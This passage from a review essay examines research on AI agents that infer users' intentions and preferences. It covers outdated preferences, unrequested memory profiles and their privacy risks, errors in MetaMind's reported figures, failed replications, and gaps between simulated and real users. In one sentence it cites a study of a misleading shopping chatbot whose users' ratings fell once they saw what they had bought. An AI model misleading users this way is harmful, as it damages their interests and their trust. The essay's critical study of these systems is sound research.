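*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period, using simulated users who gave feedback across 99 sessions. Memory kept in files helped agents choose the right preference but also led them to apply preferences outside the relevant context. Systems that retrieved separate memories did no better than agents with no memory.

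### Preferences that change without a correction

The opposite failure is to keep a preference that the user no longer holds. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who liked Socratic discussion but came to prefer direct advice after becoming a chief executive. She mentions the new job but not the new preference, so no message contradicts the stored one.

The researchers tested 25 models on questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. When a preference had changed, every model's errors matched the outdated preference more often than if they had been spread evenly across the wrong options. The best model answered 52.8% of all questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. The scores are low by design because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history. But adding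 one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points, so much of the difficulty lay in recognising that something had changed.

An agent should not discard old preferences after every major event. The same researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about preferences related to an experience each person had planned. After 17.5% of these events, between two and five of six related preferences moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Most events therefore caused no such shift, and an agent cannot infer from a promotion alone whether this executive still enjoys Socratic questions. It should become less confident in the old preference and, if the preference matters, ask the executive about it.

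Explicit changes are easier to handle. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a user whose tastes in food changed. An agent that kept rewriting its memory crossed out spicy food and pork, while a system that retrieved records by similarity had no way to demote the old ones. *TEPA* (2026) proposes revoking a memory when newer evidence conflicts with it. Neither rewriting nor revoking helps much until the user says or does something that conflicts with the record.

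### Profiles the user cannot correct

Users can correct only the mistakes they notice. The student from Seoul saw recommendations that made SAMI's mistake obvious. If an agent records that the man in the cold room is anxious about money, he may get suggestions for cheaper options for years without learning why.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. About half (52%) contained psychological insights about the user, and 28% contained personal data as defined by European law. Most of the memories (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had said, so fabrication is not the main concern.

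Successful corrections make the user model more useful to the agent, but they do not resolve the privacy objection and may strengthen it. ToM-SWE's session analysis can label a developer's messages "frustrated" or "overwhelmed". A false label is unfair to her, but an accurate one would be more useful to a manager deciding whom to promote, or to anyone who wanted to manipulate her. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the risks of manipulation and surveillance, and recommend explicit consent, disclosure of what the system stores and why, minimal retention, user-controlled deletion, and limits on who can read the profile. They also suggest keeping the user model on the developer's own machine while the coding agent runs in the cloud.

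The modelling agent's suggestions go into the coding agent's prompt, so anything a suggestion draws from the profile still leaves the machine. Deletion has to cover every tier, because if a developer erased only her overall profile, ToM-SWE could build a new one from the stored session analyses.

Dash proposes intervening earlier, with a tool called Attribution Shield that predicts what a system might infer from a message, warns the user, and suggests less revealing wording. This protects people from inferences they would not have foreseen, but gives them more to read before they send anything.

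An agent could also store less about the person and more about the task. The note "mention the cost before raising the heating" would prevent most of the trouble that "anxious about money" is meant to prevent. It reveals less if it leaks, and the man can easily tell whether it is right.

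## Whether users are better served

The note "mention the cost before raising the heating" is worth storing only if it leaves the man better off. An intent-checking agent should likewise help more users get what they want than the base model alone does, and by a large enough margin to justify the extra work. Few experiments measure this directly, and the results of those that come closest are less encouraging than the scores designers usually quote.

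### MetaMind's headline results

Zhang and colleagues report that MetaMind raised GPT-4's accuracy on ToMBench from 74.8% to 81.0% and its score on STSS, the simulated town, from 39.4 to 73.9.

The STSS gain is much larger, but about 62% of it comes from two of the six kinds of task. GPT-4 alone scored 1.2 at making appointments and 2.3 at inviting companions. All five rival methods also raised these scores, to 35–42 for appointments and 18–22 for invitations, so GPT-4 was evidently failing at something basic that almost any extra structure partly fixes. TDP, the best rival, is a fairer comparison, with an overall score of 54.4. MetaMind leads it by 19.5 points, which is still substantial for a test with only 30 episodes.

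Zhang and colleagues miscalculate the average score of GPT-4 alone on the eight social tasks from ToMBench. They give 71.5, but the eight scores average 73.8, so MetaMind's gain on these tasks is 6.7 points, not 9.0. The averages in the other six rows of that table are correct. The abstract's "35.7%" improvement on social scenarios is hard to derive from the STSS scores, which rose by 34.5 points, or 88%.

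Two tables also give different ToMBench scores for the same models:

| Model | Shorter table, without and with MetaMind | Longer table, without and with MetaMind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.7 → 81.0 | 66.7 → 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.0 → 88.6 | 81.4 → 83.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 88.6 → 90.3 | 86.5 → 88.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 90.3 → 92.2 | 90.3 → 92.2 |

The longer table is more credible, because its averages for Claude and o1 match the scores it lists for each ability. The shorter table's starting scores for both models match the longer table's scores for them with MetaMind, which suggests a copying error. If the longer table is right, Claude gained 4.0 points instead of 10.3.

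MetaMind raises o3's score by only 1.9 points, partly because o3 had fewer mistakes to fix. It removed about a fifth of o3's errors and a quarter of GPT-4's. But a gain of 1.9 points on 1,079 questions could be chance. o3 alone also scored nine points higher than GPT-4 with MetaMind. In Zhang and colleagues' own results, o1 and o3 scored above the human average of 86.1% without MetaMind, though the paper emphasises that MetaMind brings models up to human performance.

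In the blind ranking, experts put MetaMind's reply first in 81 of 120 cases, DeepSeek-R1's in 24 and GPT-4.5's in 15. MetaMind ran on GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4.5, so its structure probably explains some of its lead. But the reply that ranks first for clarity, depth and scientific rigor may not be the one the user would prefer. For example, a man who wants to save on gas might prefer one plain sentence about curtains.

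### The same design in other hands

The developers of UKA built a lightweight MetaMind as a rival to their own system and tested both on Sentient Eval, where a simulated user's mood starts at 40 out of 100. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* gives these average final moods:

| Base model | Plain prompt | Rebuilt MetaMind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 28.5 | 21.3 | −7.2 |
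| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4 | 26.9 | +1.5 |
| Seed-1.6-36B | 59.2 | 70.2 | +11.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.4 | 69.9 | +6.5 |

MetaMind raised simulated users' average final mood with three models and lowered it with the fourth, Qwen3-32B. With that model, users' average mood fell during the conversation even under the plain prompt, and it fell further with MetaMind. Each average covers 80 conversations. If final moods have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of each difference is about 4.7 points, so only one of the four differences, an 11-point gain, is clearly more than noise.

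The rebuilt MetaMind did better on the two English tests, ESConv and ExTES, where it raised the success rate in seven of eight combinations of test and model. The largest rise was from 35.7% to 55.1%, with GPT-OSS on ExTES. However, two other measures of the user's mood on ESConv were slightly lower with MetaMind than with the plain prompt.

This is weak evidence about the original system. The description of the rebuild includes the three agents but no step that scores and rewrites a draft, and that step accounted for 16 points on STSS in MetaMind's own ablation. Unlike the original, the rebuild also carries its hypothesis from turn to turn with as few changes as possible. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival system they build for comparison than their own.

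None of these objections applies to the most striking result. When the researchers replaced DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 4.6 Opus as the simulated user and judge, MetaMind went from leading the plain prompt by 11 points to trailing it by 1.2 (49.0 to 50.2). The assistant's model, Seed-1.6-36B, and its design were the same in both tests.

Dai and colleagues also found smaller gains when they tested MetaMind on SOTOPIA, at most 0.16 compared with the 0.79 that Zhang and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues tuned MetaMind's settings on GPT-4, but neither Dai and colleagues nor UKA's developers ran it on that model, so MetaMind may just work better with GPT-4. If so, someone using the design with another model should not expect the published gains.

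### Better story scores, similar conversations

A more general question is whether a model that gets better at theory-of-mind tests also gets better at helping people. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tried four ways of improving these scores on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Two were prompts. One has the model infer the user's goal and anticipate follow-up questions, and the other has it work out what the user knows and is missing. The other two were forms of training, on worked examples and by reinforcement learning. (GPT-4o received only the first of these.)

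None of the methods significantly improved performance on mathematics, physics, moral questions, programming or document editing, all tested in conversation with a simulated user. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on the question set rose from 83.2% to at most 83.4%, and every modified version of Llama did slightly worse than the original. The lack of improvement is less surprising for the mathematics problems, which leave little to infer about the user.

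The methods helped more in counselling and emotional support. GPT-4o's average score on one counselling test rose from 7.37 to 7.58 with either prompt, a statistically significant but small gain. Both kinds of training lowered Llama's scores for ethical conduct, by up to 0.40.

The researchers then recruited 100 people, each of whom chose a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, the person ranked anonymous replies from different versions of one model, and the conversation continued from their favourite. The average ranks barely differed. GPT-4o's versions were ranked from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and the version with the perspective-taking prompt averaged 2.43, compared with 2.53 for the unmodified model. If the versions were equally good, differences at least as large as those observed would arise by chance 52% of the time for GPT-4o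 and 94% of the time for Llama.

This could mean that the replies were about equally good, or that participants had strong preferences that cancelled out, since the statistic measures agreement between them. Gong and colleagues suggest that small differences between the replies and varied personal needs both contributed. Either way, no version was a clear improvement for people in general.

The prompts and worked examples raised scores on one set of stories by only 2 to 5 points, so a large effect on conversations was unlikely. Reinforcement learning was a stronger treatment, raising Llama's accuracy on another set of stories from 60.5% to 80.6%. Yet the trained model's accuracy in the question-answering conversations fell slightly, from 71.4% to 70.8%, and participants ranked its replies first 11.3% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified Llama.

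The study excluded designs with external modules, partly because their extra model calls would have made the results harder to interpret. It therefore did not test MetaMind or AutoToM, and none of its four methods compares a hypothesis with new evidence from the user. The results count against the idea that better theory-of-mind scores by themselves lead to better help, but they provide much less evidence about intent checks.

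### Whether longer reasoning helps

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three theory-of-mind tests and found that reasoning models, which think for longer, were not consistently better. They did better on ToMBench but worse on ToMATO, which uses conversations between role-played characters. Their results were mixed on HiToM, which includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks. On HiToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest. Effort made almost no difference on the other two tests.

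The paper concludes that prolonged thinking is harmful on complex social questions, but its output limit suggests a simpler explanation. The experiments limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were concentrated at exactly that length, so many of them may be cases where the model ran out of tokens before it could answer.

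The same problem affects the remedy. Cutting off Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its accuracy from 48.1% to 70.6%. This might be because it stopped overthinking or because it now always had room for an answer. Rerunning the tests with a much higher token limit would settle which explanation is right.

Even if longer reasoning does no harm, these results give little reason to expect it to improve an agent's guesses about its users. Tracking nested beliefs about where a pumpkin is hidden is also very different from working out what a man means by "It's cold in here." On ToMBench, which is closer to the second task, extra effort had no noticeable effect.

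The study also shows how much a theory-of-mind score depends on the testing method. Gong, Li and colleagues measured o3 at 81.8% on ToMBench, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported 90.3% for the same model. This 8.5-point gap is larger than MetaMind's entire gain with GPT-4.

### From the right inference to the right reply

A multiple-choice test lists the possible mental states, including the correct one, whereas an agent in a conversation first has to think of the correct one itself. Gong, Li and colleagues found that removing the answer options from HiToM raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1% but lowered that of Qwen3-8B without reasoning from 55.7% to 51.0%. On the more open-ended tests, models that reasoned before seeing the options sometimes settled on an explanation that was not listed, so a model can choose well among hypotheses that it would not have produced.

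Inferring that the man is worried about his gas bill helps him only if it changes what the agent does. If the agent would have suggested drawing the curtains anyway, he gains nothing. If the agent changes its plan, it still needs to know how to heat a room cheaply, which no test of theory of mind measures.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the benefit can shrink. Suppose an improvement raises the share of correct inferences from 75% to 81%. If the inference changes the best reply for one user in three, and the agent carries out that reply well four times in five, the share of users who benefit is

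$$0.06 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.8 = 0.016 .$$

The improvement amounts to about one user in 60. If 70% of users were already getting what they wanted, an experiment with two separate groups would need about 13,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A study of 100 people could easily miss it. The user study's null result is therefore compatible with a small real benefit, though not with the kind of gain that MetaMind's STSS score might suggest.

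An agent can also act on its inference unhelpfully. In one conversation from the first study by Gong and colleagues, a user says, "I took photos at an art gallery." The unmodified model invites questions, while the modified versions guess what the user might want to ask. The researchers regard this as proactive listening, which it is if the user had one of those questions in mind. Otherwise, the user has to read several guesses and the agent learns nothing, when it could have asked in one line what the photos were for.

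In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent may give a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping that account consistent or revising it when new evidence arrives. They recommend testing whether models of users improve anticipation, clarification and recovery from misunderstanding, over time and with different people. Recovery seems especially important for intent checks, because an agent that corrects its wrong guesses after one message may serve users better than one that guesses right slightly more often but defends its mistakes.

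### How closely simulated users match people

Most experiments on intent checks used simulated users, and there is good evidence that simulated users differ from people in ways that matter. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones. When GPT-4o simulated the customer, only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 15.3% of people's. Another simulator, UserLM-8b, gave 4.8 order numbers and similar identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. A simulated customer might open with her full name, email address, order number and order date, while a real one might say she needs help with "a return under Sarah". The simulators were also more uniformly polite. The paper concludes that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents.

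The problem extends beyond customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between their behaviour and that of real users. The simulators missed some common behaviours and produced others that real users did not show. Combining two simulators with complementary strengths was a first step towards closing the gap. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites other work in which simulated users were too predictable, cooperative and well organised.

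The bias from simulated users differs between experiments. A simulated user that states the problem fully inflates the base model's performance, which leaves less room for any check to help. One that answers every question clearly exaggerates the benefit of asking. Simulated users that have the scoring criteria notice nearly every mistake, which inflates the performance of systems that learn from corrections.

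An important strength of Sentient Eval is that its score depends on the simulated user's hidden goal. One simulated user, a fashion blogger named Wang Xiaoyun, is confused about her relationship with her first love, Zhang Hao, and wants to understand why the people involved acted as they did. Her mood rises if the assistant offers possible reasons for Zhang Hao's behaviour, and falls if it only lets her vent. An agent that infers she needs sympathy will lose points, however well it sympathises. The test therefore compares the reply with the simulated user's actual intent, which a self-check cannot do.

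However, her mood also affects how she writes. She becomes more negative when it is low, so one bad early reply can make all the later ones harder. Final moods may therefore exaggerate the difference between two assistants.

The judge is often the same model as the simulated user. On ESConv and ExTES, GPT-4o played both roles. After each turn, it judged the conversation ten times, each time choosing one of four verdicts with values from −1 to 1. The conversation counted as a success if the average was above 0.5. Averaging repeated verdicts reduces random variation but not any consistent bias in GPT-4o.

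Human judges do not fully solve the problem. The people who read UKA's conversations sometimes disagreed with DeepSeek-V3's choices, but they also disagreed with one another. Their agreement in UKA's preference tests averaged between 0.53 and 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were judging conversations between an assistant and an invented person, and even three careful readers can differ on what such a person needed.

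### What the studies of real people measured

Several of the experiments involved real people, but not all of them could show whether those people got what they wanted. The Bloom study measured how well the tutor predicted its students' messages, and the ToM-SWE study measured how often developers accepted suggestions. The 100 people in the study by Gong and colleagues had their own problems in mind, but they ranked replies and did not report whether their problems had become easier to deal with.

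Other researchers gave people a goal, such as reproducing a photograph, finding a correct program or buying a suitable product, and measured how close they came to achieving it. This makes success easy to measure, but people don't have to work out what they want.

The CollabLLM study is probably the closest to ordinary use, because its participants rated documents they had written with an assistant. But satisfaction is an imperfect measure. Liang and colleagues found that shoppers' ratings of a misleading chatbot fell sharply once the shoppers learned what they had bought, and Mirsky and colleagues warn that immediate success can hide misconceptions or excessive dependence.

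MetaMind, UKA, CToM and LiveAsset have no comparable study in which real users brought a goal and the researchers measured whether they reached it.

### The kinds of check side by side

The table shows what the best-tested example of each kind of check added. Where possible, it gives the effect of the check alone, not the whole system.

| Check | Evidence used | Outcome measured | Users | Effect | Extra cost |
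|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a draft (MetaMind) | Model's own judgement | Social goals achieved in a simulated town | Simulated characters | 57.8 → 73.9 | Up to three rewrites per reply |
| Comparing actions with the request (InferAct) | User's original words, then feedback on flagged attempts | Correct purchases | Simulated, with a small human trial | 30.0% → 47.7% | Extra model calls and the user's time for reviews |
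| Learning from surprises (Bloom) | Next message | Share of predictions rated good | Real students | 28% → 36% | Several model calls per turn and slower replies |
| Tracking hypotheses (UKA) | Next message | Final mood out of 100 | Simulated | 79.2 → 82.9 | 36 simulated reactions per turn |
| Training on predicted reactions (CToM) | Predicted reply to a draft | Success at maths, coding and writing | Simulated | +1.8, +4.1 and about +1 points | Special training and up to three hidden redrafts |
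| Training on simulated conversations (CollabLLM) | Simulated later turns | Share of users rating their document 9 or 10 | 201 people | 39.3% → 56.9% | Special training only |
| Asking better questions (Pranav M R and colleagues) | User's answers | Gain in similarity to a target picture | 76 people | 0.0085 → 0.016 | Special training and 2.8 answers per picture |
| Asking for approval of tests (TiCoder) | User's verdict on examples | Correct program chosen | 15 people | 40% → 84% | Two judgements per task |
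| Learning from corrections (LiveAsset) | Later corrections | Known requirements met when a task recurs | Simulated | 7 to 12 points above the full transcript | User must first notice and correct the mistake |

These effect sizes are not comparable, because some are in points of mood and others in points of accuracy, and some of the baselines were much stronger than others. MetaMind's 16-point gain also includes the benefit of extra attempts, and InferAct's 18-point gain depends on feedback from someone who knew the right answer.

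UKA's 36 simulated reactions use computing power, which its developers could reduce by running the reactions together and skipping them when the agent is already fairly sure. TiCoder's two judgements use the programmer's attention. Because computing power usually gets cheaper but a person's attention stays limited, designers have an understandable reason to prefer checks that don't involve the user. Those checks need another source of evidence. CollabLLM uses simulated conversations during training and requires no extra effort from the user afterwards, which makes its result with real people especially encouraging.

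No experiment has yet compared a self-check, a predicted reaction and a plain question on the same users with the same base model. Such an experiment could ask people to write down privately what they want before they start, much as ThoughtTrace participants noted their thoughts during a conversation. One group would get the base model with as many extra attempts as the self-check uses, to separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of trying again. The researchers would then compare each result with the private notes and ask people for their verdict after they had experienced the consequences, which for the man in the cold room would include his gas bill.
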